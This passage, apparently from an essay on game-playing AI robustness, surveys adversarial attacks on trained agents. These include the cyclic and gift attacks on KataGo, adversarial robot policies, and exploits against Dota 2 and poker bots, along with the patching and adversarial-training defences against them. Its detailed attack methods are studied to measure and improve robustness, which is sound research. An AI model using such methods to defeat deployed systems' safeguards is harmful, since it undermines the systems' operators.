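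| Generals.io agent | Two months, 1,147 rated games | Players on a public ladder | Among players on the ladder | None known to win reliably |

Programs that were open to players for longer didn't have more known exploits. Players found the crouching trick against the Smash Bros. network during visits to two tournaments, whereas the Generals.io agent held first place for two months. One likely reason is that the Smash Bros. network had faced too narrow a range of opponents. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by varying the heroes and items in OpenAI Five's training games. But the programs also received different amounts of training, and it's much easier for one person to try crouching than for five people to learn a new team strategy, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor mattered.

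The amount of sharing is also hard to judge without knowing what people did with the information. If 200 Arena teams read about split-pushing, tried it and lost, that would show that only experts could carry it out. If no other team tried it, the strategy might have been fairly easy, and Brockman's claim would look much weaker. The 42 wins are compatible with either case, so deciding between them would require knowing how many teams tried the strategy and how many won with it.

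A crowd can also appear to learn when nobody has, because players choose whether to come back. Suppose 1,000 people each play a program once on the first day, and 100 of them are strong players who win 20% of the time while the rest always lose. People win 20 games, or 2%. If only the strong players return on the second day and play once each, they again win 20 games, but this is now 20% of the total, so the win rate has risen tenfold although no player has improved.

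The opposite can happen if experts arrive first and beginners join later, because the beginners' losses may hide the experts' progress. Comparing each person's early games with their later ones would avoid both problems if enough people kept playing. It would not help with players who never looked for the right weakness. People had used the Go program KataGo for years before a specially trained opponent exposed a weakness in it.

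## Adversaries trained against frozen copies of strong agents

Researchers exposed KataGo's weakness by training another program solely to beat it. They kept KataGo's policy fixed, had the other program play against it about a million times, and updated only that program. In such work, the fixed agent is called the victim and the learning agent the adversary. Because the victim never changes, the adversary has the easier, single-player learning problem described in the first section.

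### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). Their victims were neural networks that another team had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from crossing a finish line. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of games.

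The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The new blocker had no access to the runner's network and received a reward only at the end of each game. It won 86% of games without learning to block or even stand up. It lay on the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without touching it.

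To find out why the adversary won, the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a constant value, so the runner could not see its opponent. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but it did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Looking odd was not enough to beat the runner, since a blocker that moved at random and one that never moved each won less than 1% of games.

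The method was less successful in other games. In a sumo match, a robot loses if it falls, so the adversary could not lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and in 88% of games one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. But against two other victims it won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The method also did poorly when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when it observes more of its opponent's joints. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which could also explain the result.

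### What an adversary's win rate measures

A trained adversary's results, like any real opponent's, give only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each side equally often. The value of the game is then 0.5, so an adversary that wins 97% of its games shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. You Shall Not Pass has two different roles, so its value is unknown. But the rise in the blocker's win rate from 47% to 86% proves that the original pair was not in equilibrium.

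A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. In small games, researchers can avoid this uncertainty by calculating the best response exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does with linear programming. Timbers and colleagues used exact answers to check their trained adversaries. In two small bluffing games, neural-network adversaries achieved 86% to 97% of the exact figure.

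Trained adversaries did not always come so close in a much larger version of two-player poker. The adversary found 98.9% of the exploitability of a player who chose at random, but only 69% for a player who always called. Always calling is about as simple as a poker strategy gets, so a trained adversary can miss a large part of even an obvious weakness.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked their own replica of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by self-play. In chess, the adversary learned to beat a version from early in the replica's training but none of the later ones. The researchers think it failed against the later versions because it never won a game to learn from. Those versions were not especially strong for chess programs, so the adversary's failure doesn't show that they couldn't be beaten.

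Timbers and colleagues propose comparing agents that are equally exploitable in theory by how much training an adversary needs to exploit them. *Beyond Reasoning* reports a related measurement for its Liar's Poker program, Solly. Challengers earned about 1 point a round against a version with only 10,000 steps of training, and less and less against later versions. This suggests Solly became harder to exploit, but the challengers may also have missed weaknesses in the later versions.

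### How the attack on KataGo worked

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo as their target because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo had learned from about 57 million games, mostly against itself. Given a board position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo normally also searches through possible continuations before moving, and the number of positions it examines is called its number of visits. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human once it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

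The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

The adversary trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the positions where it was the adversary's turn, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

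The adversary also searched before each move. A Go program normally searches as if its opponent would choose moves the way it does, but the adversary needed moves that KataGo in particular answers badly. Whenever the search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it therefore took the reply from KataGo's own network. This reply left out KataGo's search, so it could be wrong when KataGo searched further ahead in the actual game. The researchers also tried repeating KataGo's full search at each of these positions, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. They relied mainly on the network's replies without the search.

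The adversary's network began with random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo, much as the chess adversary had lost to the later AlphaZero versions. KataGo's developers had published versions from throughout its training, so Wang and colleagues started the adversary against an early, weak one and moved it to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the newest version, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits a move, and at nearly all of these stages the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on. It could learn something even from defeats, because it was also trained to predict details such as which player would control each point of the board.

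### Passing too early

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

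The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered across areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed as if it had already won, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. People usually remove hopeless stones before counting the score, but the rules used in these games leave them on the board. KataGo therefore got no points for empty areas that the adversary's stones also bordered. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, each time with an estimated chance of winning above 99.5%.

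Timbers and colleagues had found a similar flaw in their AlphaZero replica, which also passed in positions that people would have counted as wins for it. Wang and colleagues report that in a 2022 version of that study, the adversary won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. They estimate that with 800 visits the replica was somewhere between as strong as a top-300 player and slightly stronger than any human.

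These wins depend on a scoring convention, so we can learn little from them about how well the victims evaluated the position on the board. KataGo also needed only 32 visits of search per move to stop losing to this adversary. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could not pass while the result was still in doubt. A second adversary, which they trained against the modified program, won by capturing stones.

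### A ring of stones that looks safe

At first, the second adversary appears to play badly. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary then built a small, seemingly doomed group in one quarter of the board.

KataGo surrounds a group like this with a closed ring of stones. The adversary slowly places stones around the outside, trapping the ring between them and the small group within. Eventually the adversary fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which usually wins the game. Because the ring is a cycle, Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

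In the same game, the adversary began its encirclement around move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189. A player with only a few months' experience might have found the right move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of such a game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts the same empty points several times as information travels around the ring, which makes the group appear to have more room than it does. To test whether the ring shape mattered, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The difference broke the ring without changing who was ahead, the best next move or whether each group was safe. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently. This connects the mistake to the ring but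 doesn't confirm that the network counts points more than once.

Rings are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo probably encountered few of them in training. Early in its own training, the adversary captured large groups of various shapes, which worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It switched mainly to rings about halfway through and later learned to set traps further ahead, where KataGo's search was less likely to detect them.

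### How much search helps

The final adversary also beat KataGo without the restriction on passing, so the restriction had not caused the weakness. The table gives the results of these unrestricted games, in which the adversary used only 600 visits a move.

| KataGo's search | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits a move | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits a move | 50 | 82% |
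| 10 million visits a move | 50 | 72% |

With 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two results have margins of error of about 11 and 12 percentage points, so the difference between them could be luck, but the fall from 97.3% to either of them is too large to be luck.

More search helps KataGo avoid some losing moves. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. But these games were against an earlier version of the adversary. In five similar positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits a move, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits.

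Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days (about six years) on one V100 graphics processor, or about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. That much computing would be a lot for one person but feasible for a research group. About halfway through training, the adversary was already winning 94% of its games against the modified KataGo with 4,096 visits.

The result is surprising because the adversary still plays Go like a beginner. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On KGS, an online Go server, it played more than 2,300 games in a month and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage against people because its search still predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. Even so, KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the order of strength is circular.

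### Learning the attack from game records

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the strongest program available on the server at the time. With only 15 games, his true win rate could be as low as about 70%, but even that would be extraordinary against a program this strong.

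Pelrine also won after letting the program start with three, five and nine extra stones. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine then beat KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, when both used 100,000 visits a move.

The same plan worked in different positions, so it did not require replaying a winning game. The player builds a small group, lets the program form a ring around it, and surrounds the ring before the program reacts. Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, so someone who knew the plan but played Go poorly might not succeed with it. Other players have since used the plan to beat several leading programs.

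### Three years of ordinary use

KataGo came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals used it to practise and analyse games. Wang and colleagues published their first attack in late 2022. As far as they knew, nobody had exploited either of these flaws before. Somebody may have won this way by accident or without telling anyone, but the method was not widely known.

Go players and developers had found other weaknesses in Go programs. The programs often misjudged ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, sometimes failed to notice that a very large group was about to be captured, and mishandled some complicated openings. KataGo's developers had dealt with these problems with hand-written code or extra training examples. Wang and colleagues had already trained their adversary when they learned that Go programs have trouble with rings. They say nobody had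 known that the problem could be exploited consistently.

People might not discover the cyclic attack through ordinary use of KataGo. Most of them want to improve their own play, so they have little reason to spend hundreds of games on moves that look bad. The attack involves giving up most of the board and may take over a hundred moves to work. A player who gets it almost right still loses heavily and can't tell that they were close. The player who crouched at the edge of the stage in Super Smash Bros., by contrast, could see the trick work within a single game. The adversary had about a million games to learn the attack, and it started against weak versions of KataGo that it could beat with cruder attacks.

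Years of public play are therefore good evidence against weaknesses that people would find by accident or by trying something silly for a few games, but much weaker evidence against weaknesses that can be exploited only by a plan that looks hopeless until it succeeds. The Generals.io agent's two months at the top of its ladder, for example, cannot rule out a weakness of the second kind. Such a weakness may not show in an agent's results until someone exploits it. Almost no human could beat KataGo, but one expert won more than nine in ten games against it after studying the adversary's games.

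### Adversaries and people in Street Fighter

Li and colleagues trained agents for the fighting game Street Fighter II with five methods in which agents learn by competing with other agents, and trained another agent only against the game's built-in opponent. They then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained an adversary against it until the adversary stopped improving. The adversaries' average win rate ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the method and on which side of the screen the frozen agent played.

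Stronger agents were barely harder to exploit. The strongest came from league training, in which some agents specialise in finding the main agent's weaknesses while it is still learning. Playing on the left side of the screen, it was rated 600 points above the best agent from a simpler method, in which two agents learned side by side. With a gap that size, the higher-rated player should win about 97% of their games. Yet the adversaries won 94% of games against the league agent and 96% against the weaker one.

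People also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying in a defensive position and using well-timed low kicks. Li and colleagues do not report how many people played or how many games they won. The agents were far from superhuman, and the game's built-in opponent could beat most of them. People may therefore not need a trained adversary to find a weakness in a moderately strong agent, but this is weak evidence about programs as strong as KataGo.

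### Whether ordinary opponents could do the same

Someone who meets a program only on a website has far fewer resources than the KataGo adversary had. The adversary could see how KataGo's network would reply in positions that never came up in a game, and it could practise against weak early versions. It also played about a million games, which would take nearly three years even on a website that allowed 1,000 a day. The robot adversaries needed less access and saw only their victims' actions, but they still practised for 20 million time steps.

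Using an attack requires much less than finding it. Once someone has published examples of a repeatable win, other players can use it without a copy of the program. When Pelrine played JBXKata005, he had records of the adversary's games but no access to the bot's network.

Keeping a program private is not a complete defence either, because an attacker can practise on a similar public program. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking the adversary they had trained against KataGo and playing it, without further training, against two other Go programs at settings they consider superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even a few wins are notable because the best human players almost never beat these programs, but the attack is not reliable.

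People have had more success with the cyclic attack than the adversary has. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with it, and other players have used it successfully against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. One likely reason is that a person can adjust when a program replies unexpectedly, whereas the adversary's search kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made.

Some weaknesses are specific to one version of a program. As the first adversary became better at tricking the newest KataGo into passing, its win rate against an older version fell to about 22%. Keeping a program private gives some protection against such specialised attacks, but not against a weakness shared by many similarly built programs, such as the one involving rings of stones. The objection about access is strongest when a private program closely resembles no public one, because opponents could then find its weaknesses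 only by playing against it.

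## Patching an agent between sessions

A developer who learns of a weakness can change the program before its opponents come back. If the change works, the opponents lose a method that may have taken them months to find. But the change may fail against a slight variation of the method, or create a weakness the old version didn't have.

### A week of repairs to a Dota 2 bot

OpenAI changed its one-on-one Dota 2 bot several times during the championship in August 2017. On the Monday, the bot beat a professional called Pajkatt by two games to one. According to OpenAI, Pajkatt won his one game by buying a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains charges when an enemy casts spells in view of its owner, and the owner can use the charges to recover health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was usually good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced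 an early wand.

The bot trained with a few dozen approved sets of purchases, so the team added Pajkatt's set to the list and kept training. By Thursday the bot had learned to cast razes from where its opponent couldn't see it, which gives the opponent's wand no charge, a rule the team hadn't known about. OpenAI does not say that training with wands caused the new habit, but if it did, the training taught the bot more than how to counter one player's trick.

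Further training also produced a new fault. On Wednesday afternoon, the latest version lost a lot of health in the first wave of creeps because it was baiting its opponent into attacking, as it had done against copies of itself. The team had a match against Arteezy at four o'clock, so they used Monday's bot for the first wave and the new bot for the rest of the game. They finished combining the two 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived, and he lost 10–0. More self-play later removed the fault.

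Sumail's 6–0 loss on Thursday was to the newest version. He also played Wednesday's version, and OpenAI writes that "he goes 2–1" against it. The wording suggests that Sumail won two of the three games, but every other score in OpenAI's list puts the bot's wins first, so he may have won only one.

The games are weak evidence that a day's changes made the bot harder to beat. If Sumail won two of the nine games and was equally likely to win any of them, there was a one in twelve chance that both wins would come in the three games against the older version. If he won only one game, the chance that it would come against the older version was one in three.

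OpenAI thought it could fix the exploits the public had found, such as creep pulling, in much the same way as the wand problem. It did not expect this approach to be enough for the five-player game, where the program would have to handle strange situations it had never seen.

### Overnight repairs to Libratus

In January 2017, Libratus, a later poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four specialists over 20 days. Two of them, Dong Kim and Jason Les, had played Claudico. Libratus won by 147 mbb a hand and beat each of the four, as Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018).

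Claudico's biggest weakness had been rounding unfamiliar bets to a size on its list. Libratus avoided this from the third betting round on by calculating a new reply to the exact bet. In the first two rounds it usually followed a strategy calculated in advance, which covered many bet sizes, and it rounded the others.

Brown and Sandholm tested how much rounding can hurt a program in a small version of poker with three bet sizes, one of which they left out of the program's strategy. The program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb a hand when it rounded the missing size to one in its strategy, and 119 when it calculated a new reply. The gaps between bet sizes in Libratus's list were much narrower, so rounding would have hurt it far less, but the gaps still gave the professionals a weakness to look for.

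Each day, Libratus recorded which first-round bet sizes its four opponents used most. It chose several that were common and far from any size on its list, and calculated replies to them overnight. By morning some of the calculations had settled on a stable strategy, and Libratus added those replies for that day's play. The professionals' bets therefore guided the program's improvements even when those bets had not won any money.

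Patching an agent between sessions differs from modelling its opponent. Suppose a player folds too often. A program that models him will bluff more, but it will lose money if he notices and starts calling. Carnegie Mellon University contrasts this approach with Libratus, which looked for holes in its own strategy. Libratus's replies to the new bet sizes approximated equilibrium play, so they suited any opponent who used those sizes.

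Some of the overnight calculations were a partial exception because they assumed that the opponent would always choose the new bet size. Brown and Sandholm describe this approach as riskier and even exploitative. Libratus used the resulting replies only if the opponent chose that size most of the time.

The match does not show how much the repairs contributed, because the professionals never played a version without them. Libratus was already strong, having beaten the best earlier program by 63 mbb a hand in tests. The reported significance level implies a standard error of about 40 mbb for the whole match, and so about 80 for the difference between its two halves, which means that only a very large improvement from one half to the next would have been distinguishable from chance.

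### Training KataGo on rings of stones

KataGo's developers had a harder problem, because the cyclic attack exploited a neural network's misjudgement rather than a gap in a list. In December 2022, they began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played these games to the end so it could learn which rings were in danger.

The original adversary soon stopped working. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023 that used 32 visits a move. After they trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move and 7 of 40 when it used 100,000. The adversary still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. The extra training took about half as much computation as the original attack.

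On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attackers call this repair partially successful. They contrast it with the earlier rule against passing too soon, after which the passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. KataGo has no comparably simple rule for judging whether a ring is safe, so it has to learn from examples, which may not cover the next attack.

### The gift attack and larger rings

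*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more of this training would make KataGo safe. By December 2023, KataGo had received over three times as much as the May 2023 network. The developers had also added positions found by online players, which raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. The researchers attacked the December 2023 version, a later one from May 2024, and two programs of their own.

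The table gives their main results, along with earlier ones from Wang and colleagues. The visits listed are the victim's, and every adversary used 600 visits per move. The last column is the total computing used to produce each adversary, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Victim | Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Computing, as a share of the victim's |
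|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no repair) | Original cyclic attack | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with larger rings | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Adversary from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
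| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | New adversary, trained from an early version | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | New adversary, trained from the original | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer network | Retrained cyclic attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The original attack's share is 10% here, rather than the 14% given earlier, because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's own training cost higher.

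The gift attack was new and did not involve a ring. The researchers found it by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. KataGo unnecessarily lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary has arranged the stones so that this ban saves one of its own groups, which had seemed certain to die. KataGo's network receives information about which moves the rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

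The attack works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to offer the gift but not enough to detect what follows. The adversary's win rate therefore falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to its training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, with no wins in 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

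Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that Wang's team had retrained in 2023 and trained it against KataGo's May 2024 network. The adversary learned to build larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. This training took 293 V100 graphics processor-days, or 0.7% of the computing used to train that version of KataGo. The same starting adversary had needed 1,098 processor-days of further training to beat the December version, and the original adversary had needed 1,155 to beat the May 2023 version.

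So developing a new attack did not take more compute as KataGo received more of this training. The comparison is rough because the training schedules differed, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the 1,098-day run was slow partly because of its long schedule.

The repairs may have helped more against people. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who carried out the original cyclic attack by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to copy the December attack at 512 visits. He managed the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit but failed at 256 and 512. The larger rings were easier, and he beat the December version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

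### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to anticipate new attacks. They started with the unrepaired KataGo from June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat the new version.

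With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the adversary it trained on, though it seldom reached 100%. With at least 16 visits, it could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. This second result is important because patching can bring back old weaknesses. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock, and its developer answers each exploit by switching to the move that beats it. The program will be playing rock again after three patches. KataGo avoided this problem, probably because the games from earlier rounds stayed in its training data.

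The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained two new adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions, as an outside attacker would have to. One left many of its own stones open to capture on the next move. KataGo could have saved its ring by making one of those captures, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. The other adversary passed for its first few moves before building its attack. At 512 visits, the two new adversaries won 81% and 91% of games.

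Both new adversaries, like all nine from the earlier rounds, captured rings. The size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it varied between rounds, but an amateur who knows the trick can defend against any of these attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. KataGo had thousands of examples but did not learn a rule that covered all the variations.

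The defence also weakened KataGo somewhat in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the unrepaired version won 66% of games against the version that had been through nine rounds. The defended version was still far stronger than any human, but a developer whose users mostly want strong play in normal games might not accept that loss. KataGo's official training used a much smaller share of adversarial games.

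### Changing the type of network

KataGo's weakness may have come from its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and passes it outwards layer by layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch by self-play. They estimated that it played about as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits a move, and it won two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games against a retrained cyclic adversary. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with the cyclic attack, and found this the easiest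 of his successful attacks on the new victims.

The adversary's computing figure in the table, 467%, looks very large because the transformer was trained for only 563 processor-days, about a fortieth of the original KataGo's total. The extra training against the transformer took 409 processor-days. Someone starting without the original adversary would have needed far more.

The transformer had only 16 layers, so a deeper one might do better. But lack of depth is a less convincing explanation because the transformer also lost to the attack on 13-by-13 boards, where it had less distance to cover, and misjudged a ring that the researchers built on an 11-by-11 board. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against opponents that judge rings the same way may never correct its mistakes.

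Alternating the two kinds of layer may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network built this way and reports that the cyclic adversary beat it much less often. Tseng and colleagues note that this network still misjudged some ring positions. A network that resists an existing adversary may also still lose to a new one, as KataGo did after its repairs.

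### Stopping one attack and stopping the next

Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the latest adversary took 282 processor-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Defending against a known attack takes little compute because KataGo needs to find only one good answer somewhere along a familiar line of play. A new adversary can then search for any line that KataGo still misjudges.

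A developer who wants to repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them needs compute for both attack and defence, so these figures favour the defender less than they seem to. The attacks averaged 568 processor-days a round. A hundred more rounds of attacks at that rate would take about 57,000 processor-days, well above the 41,511 that Tseng and colleagues estimate for training the May 2024 KataGo. They think that training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, though nobody knows how many that would take. They also think that finding attacks with less compute would make this approach more practical.

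More search gave a stronger defence. The two new adversaries that won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits won only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and further training stopped improving their results. More search by the victim also slows the attacker's training, because it lengthens every practice game. The original adversary had still won most of its games against the unrepaired KataGo at 10 million visits. The nine rounds therefore made attacks that work at high visits harder to find, but not impossible, since the ninth adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits despite training against no more than 512.

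A stalled attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a method that worked even when KataGo searched heavily before each move. An attacker who had stopped just before that would have concluded that search protected KataGo.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, when KataGo's developers had already begun to release larger and stronger ones. The developers have kept improving KataGo since. Its news page lists version 1.16.2 of the software in June 2025, and KaTrain, a program for playing and studying with KataGo, had reached version 1.18.1 by late August 2026. Software versions are a poor guide to whether the weakness remains, because the weakness is in the networks, which the developers release separately. For example,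 the changes in KataGo version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, were mostly bug fixes.

A more important change came in about August 2026, when KataGo released networks that use transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis with the same amount of search and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. AI Sensei has a commercial interest in the upgrade, and fewer mistakes in normal games would not rule out a weakness to rings.

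The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was vulnerable, so transformers are not automatically safe. But it was much weaker than KataGo's and had no training on ring positions, so its failure does not establish whether KataGo's new networks are vulnerable too. No one appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary against them.

### How often to release a new version

If each patch removes a weakness and forces opponents to start their search again, the time between releases limits how long they can use a win they have found. Suppose they need 10,000 games to find a repeatable win. If a new version comes out every 50,000 games, they can use the win for 40,000 games. If it comes out every 12,000 games, they can use the win for only 2,000, and if it comes out every 8,000, they never find the win in time.

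The attacks on KataGo suggest that opponents don't have to start from scratch when an agent is patched. Retraining an old adversary to beat a repaired version took about an eighth to a half of the computing the original attack needed. If the opponents in the example saved as much after their first success, each later search would take 1,250 to 5,000 games. Even if a new version appeared every 8,000 games, they could then use a winning strategy for 3,000 to 6,750 games before the next one.

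Frequent releases help little if they don't fix the weakness. The adversary trained against 17 successive KataGo networks, released over about four months, and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. It also beat the earlier networks of the same design, going back to March 2023. Its win rate collapsed only after the developer added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training.

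Libratus changed much faster. Its four opponents together played about 6,000 hands a day, and the match results imply a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds a hand. By the games-to-profit formula, they would have needed an average edge of about 300 mbb a hand to have a 95% chance of being ahead after one day. They could not have confirmed a smaller edge from their results before the next morning's changes, though they might still have spotted a bad reply by studying individual hands. The overnight repairs covered only bet sizes, so other weaknesses could have lasted the whole match.

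To patch a weakness, a developer also has to know about it. Pajkatt beat the Dota 2 bot in front of its developers, Libratus recorded the poker professionals' bets, and Go players and researchers sent in positions that KataGo had misplayed. If players keep a winning method to themselves, as gamblers at the casino poker machines had reason to do, a developer can release new versions every week without fixing the weakness, unless someone on the development team finds it too.

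## Agents that adapt during play

When a program changes only through patches, players can keep using a winning method against it until its developers release the next version. A program that adapts during play can respond by itself, sometimes within a few rounds. It can also win more from weak opponents than an equilibrium strategy would, but adapting gives its opponents some control over how it plays.

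### The price of playing it safe

The first of the rock-paper-scissors contests described earlier did not allow the uniformly random player. Billings (1999) told entrants in *RoShamBo Programming Competition* that they shouldn't want to submit it anyway, because it couldn't exploit the weaker programs and was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack".

That guarantee is not quite right. The random player expects to score zero against everyone, which is also the average score for the whole field, since every point one program wins is a point another loses. But an average score doesn't always earn a middle rank. If nine skilled programs tied with one another and each won 1,000 points from a program that always plays rock, the random player would score about zero and finish tenth out of eleven. The contest included some easy targets of this kind, a standard set of "dummy bots" that Billings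 supplied.

In a later online contest that ranks programs by the share of matches they win, random entries tend to rank near the middle. They win about half of their matches, while the top programs win 80% to 90%, according to RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Billings called random play "optimal" and play that makes the most of an opponent's weaknesses "maximal". A program that aims for maximal play must give up some safety, so an opponent who predicts it better can beat it. Random play was also beaten in practice, when Tim Dierks's unofficial entry, Nostradamus, reverse-engineered the contest's random number generator and scored 100% against the random player.

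### Remembering lost games

The simplest way to adapt is to avoid losing the same game twice. Chess programs usually take their first moves from an opening book. Robert Hyatt's program Crafty played over 20,000 games a year on internet chess servers. Hyatt (1999) reports that many people looked for a weak line in Crafty's opening book, played it repeatedly until they found a way to win, then replayed the winning game many times.

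At first, Hyatt removed these lines by hand. Crafty was playing about 55 games a day, so someone who found a win in the morning might use it several times before Hyatt edited the book. He then programmed Crafty to edit the book itself.

Chessprogramming wiki's *Book Learning* quotes Robert Hyatt's description of two methods that his program Crafty uses. After a loss, Crafty never again plays the last book move from that game, and it also marks down several earlier moves so that it leaves the bad line sooner. The second method can judge a line before the game ends. Crafty records its evaluation of the position after each of its first ten searches outside the book. It marks the line as bad if the evaluation starts well but keeps falling, which may mean that it accepted a pawn it should have refused, and as good if the evaluation starts badly but keeps rising.

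Michael Buro developed a more systematic method for Logistello, an Othello program that beat the human world champion 6–0 in 1997. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) starts from a simple strategy that normal search cannot counter: "If you have won a game, try it the same way next time." A program that neither learns nor varies its moves will lose to this strategy every time.

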